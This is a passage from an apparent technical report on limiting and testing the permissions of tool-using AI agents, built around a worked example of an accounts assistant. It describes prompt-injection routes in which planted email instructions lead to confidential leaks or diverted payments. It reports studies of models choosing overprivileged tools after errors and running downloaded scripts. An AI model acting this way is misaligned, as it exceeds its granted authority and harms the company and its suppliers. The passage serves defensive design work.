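These runs left out the component that carries information from one request to the next. With that component, SEAgent used about a third more tokens on API-Bank, and tasks with one or two tools took over 5 seconds instead of about 2. In longer conversations between several agents, SEAgent used fewer tokens than the undefended system. Checking the rules took 3 to 6 milliseconds.

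The rate of wrongly blocked tasks would not stay low for the accounts assistant. Incoming mail is unfiltered material from outside, and a payment is a sensitive write operation, so the first rule would block every payment of an emailed invoice. The company would have to write an exception for its most common task.

Exceptions can also undo the protection. Both tasks that SEAgent wrongly blocked involved a Wikipedia search, and Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would unblock them, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could plant instructions there.

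### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

An agent may still pick a more powerful tool than the task needs, if its permissions allow it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could each do the job, three of which had more privilege than necessary. The lower-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

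Six of the 11 models used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones in over 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 percent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models did this more often after errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in 5 scenarios, but used one in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two.

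Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of overpowered tools. With such training, one small Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its use of overpowered tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training aimed directly at overpowered tool use worked better, reducing it to 27.0 percent in Qwen3-8B with almost no loss in its general test scores. An instruction to prefer the least powerful tool also helped, but less once tools had started to fail.

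Parkinson and colleagues reran the 544 scenarios on eight models to see whether it helps to show the agent the privilege scores described earlier. The table gives the results for the largest Qwen model they tested, Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the agent was given | Stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones | Stronger tool at any point | Task finished with weaker tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
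| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the agent's use of a stronger tool. The agent tried all three weaker tools, got an error from each, and then used a stronger one, although any of the weaker tools would have worked on a second attempt. The instruction may have done more than the labels because it told the agent to retry. Irrelevant labels showing response times helped none of the models, so the benefit came from the information about privilege and not just from the extra text.

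A low rate of overuse can also mean that the agent isn't finishing its work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a stronger tool, but without extra help it completed only 19.9 percent of tasks, because it usually stopped and reported the errors. Llama-3.1-8B completed 82.0 percent of tasks without labels but 45.2 percent with them, and it often failed because it called tools that did not exist.

Newer models have replaced most of those in both experiments, so the exact rates may be out of date. Still, even with labels and an instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool than it needed in 39 percent of scenarios. If a task never needs the stronger tool, removing it is safer than asking the agent to avoid it.

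### The work of writing and maintaining policies

The main objection to all of these designs is that someone must write and update the policies, so the work moves from testing the agent to specifying the task. How fast that work grows depends on what the rules cover. If people write rules for each kind of task, the number of rules grows with the number of kinds, so ten kinds with four rules each need 40 rules. SEAgent instead needs five labels for each tool, so five tools need 25 labels and a sixth adds five more. Its rules about paths can stay the same if the new tool fits them.

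Language models could write most of the policies, as they do for Progent. *NOMOS* (2026) converts a company's written policies into automatic checks on tool calls. The success rate of attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks fell to zero, from 46.5 percent with one model and 44.1 percent with another. A few attacks on the travel tasks still succeeded. In one, the agent created a calendar event for the attacker because the converted rule was weaker than the written clause. In another, it emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, which the written policy did not forbid.

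Comparing the rule with the written policy would catch the first of these failures, but to catch the second, somebody has to notice that the policy itself is incomplete. The zero for banking also excludes payments that planted instructions diverted to payees the user already knew, because AgentDojo doesn't count those as successful attacks.

People also have to check labels that a model has drafted. Ji and colleagues had a language model label the tools and people correct the labels. Iyer and Babu had two people label each tool and used the higher risk level when the two labels differed, which is safer but adds authorisation steps.

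There is little evidence on wrongly blocked actions, but one experiment resembles the case of the accounts assistant. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that allowed payments only to listed payees, using AgentDojo's banking tasks and two models from 2026. With no attack under way, task completion fell from 100 to 80 percent on both models because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The attack never succeeded against either model even without the gateway, so the gateway could not reduce the attack's success rate, though it did block seven calls that the attacker wanted.

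The experiment had only 20 cases per condition, and a single payment caused the whole drop, so 20 percent is not an estimate of what a company should expect. Companies often take on new suppliers, though, so the problem is common. Surapani and colleagues argue that evaluations should count wrongly refused calls, delays and users' time as well as blocked attacks.

Sandboxes and enforcement layers also need upkeep. Progent can run as a separate program without changes to the agent, but then it cannot control tools built into the agent. Controlling those takes a few lines of code inside the agent, which developers must keep working as the agent changes. *Authority Is Not a String* says that developers must check its connection points against each agent framework they use. The amount of upkeep depends mainly on how many frameworks and machines a company has and how often they change, and much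 less on the number of tasks.

The objection is right that the work moves, but the new work can stay useful for longer. A company that switches to a new model has to repeat its behavioural tests, whereas a rule about who may receive mail stays valid. New kinds of task, however, may require new rules even if the model stays the same. Writing policies is therefore most worthwhile for an agent like the accounts assistant, which does the same few jobs every month while the models behind it keep changing. It is least worthwhile for a general assistant whose users ask for something different every day.

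### Limiting mail to known suppliers

Suppose the company lets the accounts assistant send mail only to addresses in its supplier records. The reviewer can sort outgoing mail by recipient and content, which gives six kinds of call:

| Recipient | Ordinary content | Confidential content |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier the task concerns | Needed for the job | Still to test |
| Another known supplier | Still to test | Still to test |
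| Anyone else | Blocked | Blocked |

The rule removes two of the six kinds from behavioural testing. For these, the reviewer checks that the rule works, covers copied recipients as well as the main one, and relies on supplier records the assistant cannot change. Nobody needs to estimate how often a stranger could persuade the assistant by email to send a contract to the stranger's address.

The rule also prevents the assistant from getting a supplier's bank details changed by emailing a purchasing clerk, because it can no longer email anyone who isn't a supplier. Staff who relied on its messages will have to get the information some other way.

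A stricter rule would allow mail only to the supplier that the current task concerns. This would block the middle row too, but a person or program would have to identify the right supplier for each request without relying on the text of an incoming email. Limiting the file search's login to the invoices folder would help with the right-hand column, because the assistant could no longer find payroll or most contracts. Confidential attachments in the accounts mailbox would still need tests, and payments need their own limits.

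If the company takes on ten new suppliers a month and spends six minutes checking and adding each one, maintaining the list takes an hour a month. The assistant can't reply to a new supplier's emails until someone adds that supplier to the list.

The calendar tool would leave the mail rule intact. Text in an invitation might persuade the assistant to email the wrong supplier, so the middle row would need new tests, but the bottom row would stay blocked. Python with network access would give the assistant a way around the mail rule, so the bottom row would need checking again. The company could prevent this by running Python in a sandbox with no network, but the assistant would then lose the proposed network access. Allowing connections only to certain network addresses would keep some of that access, but the company would have to maintain a second list.

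## Finding combinations of permissions that are unsafe together

An unsafe combination is a set of permissions that are each acceptable alone but together make a forbidden outcome reachable. For example, a reviewer who looks at each of the accounts assistant's tools alone could reasonably approve both its file search, which cannot send anything out of the company, and its mail tool, which cannot open a contract. Together, the two tools let the assistant mail a contract to a stranger.

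A combination of permissions can be unsafe even if no data leaves the company. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database tool cleared for confidential records and a planning tool cleared only for ordinary internal ones. If an agent passes records from the first to the second, the planning tool handles confidential data without the access controls that the company requires. The paper also cites tests of 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools. Of the 365 confirmed vulnerabilities, 302 appeared only when the agent used several tools, so checking tools one at a time would have missed about five in six.

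### Abilities, rules and closure

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models the problem with points and rules. Each point stands for an ability, which is something the agent can bring about. Each rule has one or more preconditions and a result, and it fires only when the agent has all the preconditions. The closure of a set of abilities is everything the agent can eventually reach. To find it, start with the set *A* and keep applying the rules:

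*C*₀ = *A*

*C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ plus the result of every rule whose preconditions are all in *C*ᵢ

The procedure stops when a round adds nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden ability.

Three points are enough to show why separate approval fails. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be harmless abilities and *f* a forbidden one, with a single rule that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*:

| Starting set | Closure | Safe? |
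|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ | *u*₁ | Yes |
| *u*₂ | *u*₂ | Yes |
| *u*₁ and *u*₂ | *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f* | No |

Spera calls this non-compositionality, meaning that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. It happens only because the rule has two preconditions. If every rule had just one, combining the sets would not let the agent reach anything it couldn't already reach with one of them. A reviewer could then check *n* tools in *n* separate inspections and miss nothing.

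In this model, an extra ability can make more rules fire but can never stop one from firing, so removing a permission from a safe set always leaves a safe set. If the accounts assistant's five tools are safe together, all 32 possible sets of those tools are safe too. The reviewer therefore needs to inspect only the full set instead of all 2ⁿ possible sets.

Rules with several preconditions are common in practice. Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6 percent contained at least one step that needed several earlier results together. The tasks were mostly ordinary, and an automatic method identified the steps, so the figure does not measure how many tasks contain an unsafe combination.

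### The closure of the accounts assistant's permissions

Suppose the assistant's payment tool pays only into bank accounts listed in the supplier records, and a purchasing clerk updates those records whenever the accounts department emails a change. The reviewer might write five rules:

| Rule | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read mail | Receive a stranger's instructions |
| 2 | Search company files | Hold confidential text |
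| 3 | Receive a stranger's instructions; hold confidential text; send mail to anyone | **Confidential text reaches a stranger** |
| 4 | Receive a stranger's instructions; send mail to anyone | Get a supplier's bank details changed |
| 5 | Get a supplier's bank details changed; look up suppliers; schedule payments | **Money reaches a false supplier** |

The two results in bold are forbidden. The procedure then runs as follows:

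1. The assistant starts with five abilities, one for each tool.
2. Rules 1 and 2 fire, which makes seven abilities.
3. Rules 3 and 4 fire, which makes nine, including the first forbidden one.
4. Rule 5 fires, which makes ten, including the second forbidden one.
5. No other rule can fire, so the procedure stops.

Checking all ten pairs of tools would have found neither problem. The leak needs three tools (read mail, search files and send mail), and the false payment needs four (every tool except the file search).

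Limiting outgoing mail to known suppliers, as the previous section proposed, removes the assistant's ability to send mail to arbitrary addresses, so rules 3, 4 and 5 cannot fire. The closure stops at seven abilities and contains nothing forbidden.

The agent can get around the mail limit by running Python with network access. The reviewer can record this as a sixth rule, that running Python gives the ability to send mail to anyone. Rules 3, 4 and 5 then apply again, which makes both forbidden outcomes reachable again. The calendar only adds a second source of instructions from strangers, so under these rules it doesn't make any forbidden outcome reachable.

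The closure does not show how likely any of this is. Rule 1 treats the model as if it might follow any instruction it reads, although a well-trained model ignores most planted instructions. Like Miller and Shapiro's outer limit on authority, the procedure can therefore give only two answers: "no", which holds as long as the rules are complete, or "maybe".

### The cost of different questions

Computing a closure takes little time. For each rule, the program keeps a counter of its missing preconditions. When the agent gains an ability, the program lowers the counter of every rule that needs it, and a rule fires when its counter reaches zero. With *n* abilities and *m* rules of up to *k* preconditions each, the program handles each ability once and lowers each counter at most *k* times, so the time grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*, written O(*n* + *mk*). For the accounts assistant, that is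 at most 10 + 5 × 3 = 25 steps. A system with 1,000 abilities and 5,000 such rules would need at most 16,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

A reviewer who gets a "maybe" will want to know which permissions are responsible. An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one member makes it safe. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. But the paper's own definition allows a quick test. The program computes the closure of the whole set, then computes it again with each member left out in turn, which takes five runs for a set of four tools. The set is minimal if the first closure contains something forbidden and none of the others do.

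Listing every minimal unsafe set can take far longer. Suppose a leak takes ten steps and the agent has two interchangeable tools for each step. Any choice of one tool per step is a minimal unsafe set, so 20 tools produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. The hardness result that *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) cites is about this kind of listing.

The accounts assistant has only two minimal unsafe sets under the five rules, and both include reading mail and sending mail. Limiting either tool would make both sets safe. The assistant cannot do its job without reading mail, so limiting outgoing mail is the obvious choice.

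A company needs only one closure run, not the full list, to learn whether its agent is safe. Re-running the check after a change also takes little computation. Spera's second paper shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a database query language, and borrows a method that updates an earlier result instead of starting again. The method is useful mainly for a larger calculation of everything the agent could safely gain next.

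### Rights that programs can create and pass on

The accounts assistant has a fixed list of tools. Some agents can also create accounts, start other agents and give them credentials, so a reviewer cannot write down all the points in advance.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem with a table of rights like the one for Tymshare's compiler. In their model, a command checks whether certain rights are in the table and, if they are, changes the table. It can add or delete rights and create or destroy users or files. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right somewhere in the table where it was not before.

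"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models permissions as a table showing which rights each user or program has over each object, along with commands that change the table. It proves that the question of whether these commands could ever add a particular right to a cell that lacked it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. The commands can make the table imitate any computer program, using new rows and columns as memory. Predicting whether a right will appear is then as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do for every program.

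A company may still be able to check its own system. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can detect ambiguity in every grammar, but people have proved that particular languages are unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though they did not consider such systems very realistic.

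*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, one of which several textbooks had copied. The corrections did not change the main result. The 2006 paper also confirmed that the one-operation case is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for all such systems.

The number of conditions each command tests also matters. Bishop (1988) notes in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that, for systems that never delete anything, the safety question is decidable if each command tests a single condition but undecidable if commands can test two. In Spera's model, the same step from one condition to two makes tool-by-tool approval unreliable.

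The take-grant model avoids undecidability by fixing the rules in advance. It has four:

- Take: a party with a "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds.
- Grant: a party with a "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own.
- Create: a party can create a new party or object and hold rights over it.
- Remove: a party can give up its own rights over something.

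The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with presenting such a system in 1976, the same year as the undecidability proof. Its safety question can be decided in linear time, even though parties can create new objects without limit. If the system doubles in size, the check takes about twice as long.

The check is fast because it does not have to try sequences of commands. Bishop explains that when two active parties cooperate, a take or grant right between them lets rights pass in both directions. Every member of a connected group can get any right that another member holds. The algorithm follows connections to find these groups and the paths that join them.

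Suppose the accounts assistant could start helper agents and grant them its credentials. The reviewer could treat the assistant and its helpers as one group whose members all share the same rights. Assuming they all cooperate is prudent, because planted instructions may get an agent to cooperate with an attacker. The check would still take little computation as long as the agents could pass on rights only in these fixed ways. That would no longer be guaranteed if they could write their own programs for creating logins and assigning rights.

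However, tracking rights is not enough to protect confidential files, because information can spread even when rights don't, as it did when Alice sent Bob copies of the password file. Bishop uses separate rules for how information spreads, and the accounts managers would need those rules too.

### Permissions held by several agents

Suppose the company replaces its purchasing clerk with an agent that updates supplier records on request. The accounts assistant cannot change bank details, and the purchasing agent cannot make payments, so each might pass its own review. If they can message each other, the reviewer should pool their abilities and compute one closure for both. The time this takes grows with the total number of abilities and rules, not with the number of possible groups of agents.

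Pooling the permissions of every agent in a large company would produce many false alarms, because some agents have no contact with one another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes mapping which agents can influence which. The map has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads. If two agents can exchange messages, the map has arrows in both directions, because an agent that only receives tasks may still send back results containing planted instructions. The company also sets a threshold so that the map leaves out minor influence.

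The map also lets reviewers see approval authority. An agent may have no access to payroll but be able to approve another agent's request for it. A list of the first agent's permissions would not show this influence.

In Parisel's model, it is enough to check every ordered pair of agents within each connected group. Twenty connected agents have 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, and forty have 1,560. Checking pairs is enough only because the model defines collusion as something two agents can do. In Spera's model, a rule might need one ability from each of three agents, and a check of pairs could miss it.

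### How common unsafe combinations are

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured unsafe combinations in ClawHub, a public registry of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent. Its system, SkillReact, checks for eight abilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting programs. It flags a skill or a pair of skills that has all the abilities in any of ten forbidden patterns. The most common pattern is reading files and sending data out.

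They tried to download all 5,128 entries in the registry and got 1,520 skills. Checking each skill individually, the scanner flagged 869 and passed the other 651. Those 651 form 211,575 pairs, and the scanner flagged 47,075 of them, or 22.25 percent.

Most of the flags were false alarms. The scanner searches for fixed patterns in code and text, so a sentence saying that a skill needs no passwords could count as evidence that it uses them. A pair of skills can match several forbidden patterns, and the flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches in total. Two language models and a person examined 200 of these matches, 20 for each pattern. The person judged 2 of the 20 file-and-network matches to be real risks. For privilege escalation, in which one skill reads system settings and the other starts programs, the person judged 9 of the 20 to be real. After weighting by how common each pattern is, an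 estimated 18.2 percent of all matches were real, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.3 to 27.4 percent.

This is about 4 percent of all pairs, if the matches for any one pair tend to be all real or all false. Wang and colleagues did not test that assumption. They also relied on a single human auditor, who saw the language models' answers before deciding. The auditor agreed with the models in all 159 cases where the two models agreed with each other, which could mean that the models were accurate or that their answers influenced the auditor.

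Even at a 4 percent rate, real risks accumulate because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of skills. Ten skills chosen at random from the 651 would form 45 pairs, of which the scanner would flag about ten and about two would be real risks. Twenty skills would form 190 pairs, with about 42 flags and eight real risks. These figures are rough because people don't choose skills at random, but doubling the number of skills would give the reviewer about four times as many flags to read.

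Wang and colleagues next tested whether models would act on such a combination. They gave Claude models the text of risky pairs of skills and asked them directly to download a script and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 main trials and also issued the command to run the script in 36 of them. In a rerun with nine trials per model, Haiku 4.5 issued both commands every time, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates may be out of date.

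A control experiment then kept the request the same and varied the skills, using six models from other developers:

| Skills shown to the model | Complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed, so the risky pair did not make the models more willing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine which actions are available, while the model determines which ones are used. The trials support the claim about the model better than the claim about the skills. The six models in the control had no tools connected, so complying meant only giving a compliant answer. The Claude models had a shell throughout and could have issued the commands without either skill.

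A safe closure and a well-behaved model are therefore separate kinds of evidence for a reviewer. The closure check, like the mail rule, is still valid when the model is replaced, but the reviewer can't rely on the old model's record of refusals.

Whenever a user adds a skill, SkillReact can run the closure-style check in under a millisecond, comparing the combined abilities of all installed skills with the ten patterns. The check also catches patterns that need three skills, although the 22.25 percent figure covers only pairs.

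### When the order of actions matters

A closure contains no information about order. Suppose a company allows actions *a* and *b*, but not *a* followed by *b*. A list of permitted actions cannot express this rule. If it includes both actions, it permits the forbidden sequence. If it leaves out *b*, it blocks *b* even when *a* has not happened.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give an example from software deployment. An agent may select a new version of a program that nobody has reviewed, and it may direct customers to the selected version, but it may not direct customers to an unreviewed one:

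| Sequence | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Select the unreviewed version, record a review, direct customers to it | Yes |
| Select the unreviewed version, direct customers to it | No |

The last action is identical in both sequences, so a check that uses only the current call will either allow both or block both. The enforcement layer has to record whether the review took place. The accounts assistant needs a similar rule that blocks payments to a supplier whose bank details have changed until somebody has confirmed the change by phone.

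Checking every possible sequence would be hopeless. With five tools there are 5⁴ = 625 sequences of four calls, and with ten tools there are 10,000. The enforcement layer usually needs to remember only a few facts, however, such as whether the assistant has opened a confidential file. With *n* kinds of call and *b* yes-or-no facts, there are

*n* × 2ᵇ

cases to consider. Five kinds of call and three facts give 40 cases, and ten kinds of call give 80. The number of cases therefore grows in a straight line with the number of kinds of call but doubles with each extra fact.

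Schneider and colleagues keep the memory small by recording one main fact, the sensitivity of the most confidential data the agent has touched. This sensitivity is rated on four levels and can only go up during a session. In one of their examples, an agent looks up employees' salaries and then tries to upload a file to an outside service. The system blocks the upload and ends the session. Under this rule, an accounts assistant could not open a contract and then email a supplier about an ordinary invoice in the same session.

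Zhu and Wang tested a more detailed system, which checks each change to the agent's plan as well as each action. It blocked all 48 cases in which the agent's plan had drifted outside its task and completed all 48 matching legitimate cases. A simpler checker that tracked the sequence of actions let 11 of the drifted cases through because the violation lay elsewhere, for example in an out-of-date approval. Both checkers worked from task descriptions with a fixed, finite vocabulary. Someone would have to write one for each of the accounts assistant's tasks.

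### Finding the rules

Spera notes a provisional patent on the paper's methods but acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians described the same kind of rule-following in the 1970s, and security researchers have studied combinations of permissions for decades. Spera's contribution is to apply these ideas to agents. The age of the mathematics is reassuring for a reviewer, because the procedure is well understood and its answers are correct for the rules it is given.

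The calculation depends on someone knowing the rules. If a rule is missing, an unsafe agent can look safe, and the calculation won't show that the rule is missing. The calendar looked harmless earlier because none of the five rules covered private appointments.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent with access to a calendar can leak private information without any attacker. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why in an email. The accounts assistant could make the same mistake with a supplier. To cover this, the reviewer has to add the leak as a forbidden outcome, along with a rule that it becomes reachable when an agent can both read the calendar and email suppliers. The closure then shows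 that access to the calendar is unsafe, even with the mail limit in place.

Doshi and colleagues propose finding such rules with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and other high-risk industries. The reviewer lists everyone the agent affects, what each of them values and how they could lose it. The reviewer then works back to the behaviour that would cause each loss and writes a precise rule to prevent it. For the calendar agent, one rule might block email after the agent has read the list of events. This rule is safe but crude, because the agent has to read the events to find the clash and then email people about it. A more flexible rule would hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email.

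They also checked a small model of their approach with Alloy, a program that searches all sequences of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found leaks of private data. It found none once the rules were added, but it could only look for the kinds of leak the researchers had described.

Spera suggests learning rules from records of what agents have done, but lists this as an open problem. Records of normal work would help mainly with rules that describe ordinary tasks.

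Without a method for finding rules, a careful reviewer might check every pair and every group of three tools. Five tools give 10 pairs and 10 groups of three, or 20 combinations. Ten tools give 165 combinations, and twenty give 1,330. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of tools, and the reviewer would still miss combinations of four, such as the one behind the false payment.

General labels can replace much of this work. Schneider and colleagues give each tool a policy that sets how sensitive its data may be, whether it can send data outside, and which parts of the network it may use. A program combines the policies by keeping the strictest limit of each kind. People write one policy per tool, or fewer if tools share policies, so the amount of writing grows at most in proportion to the number of tools.

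The program has to combine the whole set of policies, because here too, checking only pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Each pair of tools has a zone in common, but no zone allows all three.

Adding a tool can only make the combined policy stricter, so Schneider and colleagues argue that a reviewer need assess only the new tool's contribution, not the whole set again. This holds if the labels are correct and cover every kind of harm that matters. Their labels would not record, for example, that a purchasing clerk acts on emails from the accounts department.

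The price of general labels is that they block many combinations. Schneider and colleagues tried their design on 32 tools that shared 16 policies:

| Setting | Pairs of policies blocked | Groups of three blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool needs clearance for the most sensitive data in the set | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Tools may share sensitive data, but it cannot go outside | 42.5% | 60.5% |

These rates depend on the mix of tools and do not measure how much legitimate work the design would block. But under both settings, the email policy was incompatible with all 15 others. An accounts assistant with the same labels could not have a mail tool and a file search tool at the same time, so the company would have to split the job between sessions or write an exception. The exception would need the same analysis of combinations that the labels were meant to replace.

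## Testing behaviour: which cases and how many trials

Closure analysis can show that a forbidden outcome is impossible, but if the outcome remains possible, a tester has to run the agent to estimate its probability. The tester must choose which situations to try and how many runs to make. If the tester picks the situations well, their number can grow slowly as the agent is allowed more actions. The number of runs depends mainly on how rare a failure has to be and on what the company wants to claim.

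### Covering many combinations with few tests

A tester can describe a situation using a few factors. For the accounts assistant, five yes-or-no factors would give 32 combinations, and twenty would give over a million.

Testing pairs of factors takes less work. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has four settings (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), which makes 40 pair settings to try. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, works through the same count on its website. One test sets all five factors at once, so it covers ten of the 40. Six tests can cover them all:

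| Test | Hidden instruction in the email | Bank details differ from records | Invoice over 500 dollars | Marked urgent | Search finds a confidential file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations of their values, so these tests have two-way coverage. In general, a set of tests has *t*-way coverage if it includes every combination of values for every group of *t* factors, and a table of such tests is called a covering array. This array never combines a hidden instruction, different bank details and an urgent mark, though a real fraud might have all three. Three-way coverage would take ten tests.

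The savings increase with the number of factors. Take a word processor with ten on/off settings, such as bold and italic. A NIST (2019) tutorial counts 120 groups of three settings, each with eight possible values, or 960 combinations. Every test contains 120 of them, so no array could have fewer than eight tests. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, cover all 960 with 13. They also give the example of a control panel with 34 switches:

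| Method | Growth with *n* on/off factors | 10 factors | 34 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 17 billion |
| A separate test for each pair setting | 4 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 180 | 2,244 |
| Three-way covering array | Roughly in proportion to log *n* | 13 | 33 |

In general, the size of a covering array grows roughly in proportion to

*v*ᵗ log *n*

for *n* factors with *v* values each. Extra factors are therefore cheap, and NIST has built arrays for more than 2,000 of them. Extra values are expensive. With four values per factor instead of two, three-way coverage of ten factors takes 151 tests instead of 13. Raising *t* is expensive too. The panel with 34 switches needs 85 tests for four-way coverage, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimated in 2004 that a system with 20 inputs of ten values each might need 20,000.

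### The interaction rule

Whether three-way coverage is enough depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. NIST researchers studied this between 1999 and 2004 by reading reports of real failures and counting the conditions behind each one. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing scientific data. A single condition was enough to trigger 67 percent of the failures. Two or fewer accounted for 93 percent, and three or fewer for 98 percent.

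Other software showed a similar pattern. Of 109 recalls of medical devices, 97 percent involved faults that testing all pairs of conditions would have caught, and the most complex fault took four conditions to trigger. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of failures, and none needed more than six. NIST's interaction rule states that most failures come from one or two conditions, and progressively fewer come from three or more. NIST still reports that it has not seen a failure that involved more than six.

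If no failure needs more than six factors, six-way coverage would find every failure that the chosen factors and values can express. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls four-way to six-way testing "effectively exhaustive", but warns that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect. The evidence is also incomplete, because only 109 of the 342 recalls in the medical records had enough detail to count the conditions. A failure that needs seven conditions is harder to notice and trace than one that needs two, so it is less likely to appear in such records.

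### Whether the rule carries over to agents

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limited their result to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose variables have a small set of distinct values. An agent meets neither condition. The accounts assistant acts in sequences, and the text of an email can take more values than anyone could list. A tester can reduce the text to a yes-or-no variable for whether it contains a hidden instruction, but one wording of that instruction may work where a thousand others fail.

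NASA's Remote Agent, an expert system that planned spacecraft operations without human intervention, is the closest thing to an agent in the older evidence. Testing all pairs of input values found over 80 percent of two classes of fault in its planning software, but only about half of the faults in its engine and interfaces.

Order is partly a solved problem. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe sequence-covering arrays, in which every *t* events occur in every possible order, perhaps with other events in between. For pairs of events, two tests are always enough, because the tester can list the events in any order and then reverse the list. Larger groups take more:

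| Events | All possible orders | Tests for every order of 3 events | Tests for every order of 4 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 8 | 29 |
| 6 | 720 | 10 | 38 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 14 | 72 |

Adding a sixth tool to the current five would require only two more tests for groups of three and nine more for groups of four. But these arrays were designed for people who connect each device once, in a fixed order. A tester cannot make the accounts assistant call its tools in a given order, because the model chooses the order, and the model may call the payment tool twenty times.

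Because the model's output varies randomly, the tester has to run each case many times. If the assistant mishandles a certain case once in 100 runs, a single run has a 99 percent chance of missing the fault. The tester needs about 300 runs of that case for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault, so an array of 13 cases needs about 3,900 runs.

One direct comparison suggests that combinatorial coverage adds little to tests of language models. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to unsafe requests and how two in-car assistants, one of them BMW's, recommend places to visit. They described each request as a combination of features such as politeness, slang, topic and spelling errors, then had a model write requests to match. In the safety tests, a method based on four-way coverage found about as many failures as random combinations. Their own method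 keeps the requests that came closest to causing a failure, recombines their features and tries again. It found 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods on average, and up to 4.3 times as many.

Failures were common in these systems, though. In the safety tests, the guided search produced a failure in 27 to 80 percent of its attempts, depending on the model. Random tests do well when failures are common, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods would rank on an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs. The systems also answered questions rather than making payments or sending mail.

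The interaction rule is even less reliable when someone is attacking the agent. It describes how many conditions it takes to trigger an ordinary fault, but an attacker can deliberately keep adding conditions until an attack works.

The rule is better justified for the enforcement layer and the other ordinary code around the model. A tester can feed that code any calls in any order without running the model, and each test needs only one run if the code gives the same answer every time. Developers often neglect these tests. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) looked at the points in real agent software where the code branches according to the model's output. The developers' tests tried every outcome at 63 of the 165 points that handle tool actions and 15 of the 30 that enforce policies. Filling those gaps takes little work compared with running the agent thousands of times.

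### Finding cases that existing tests miss

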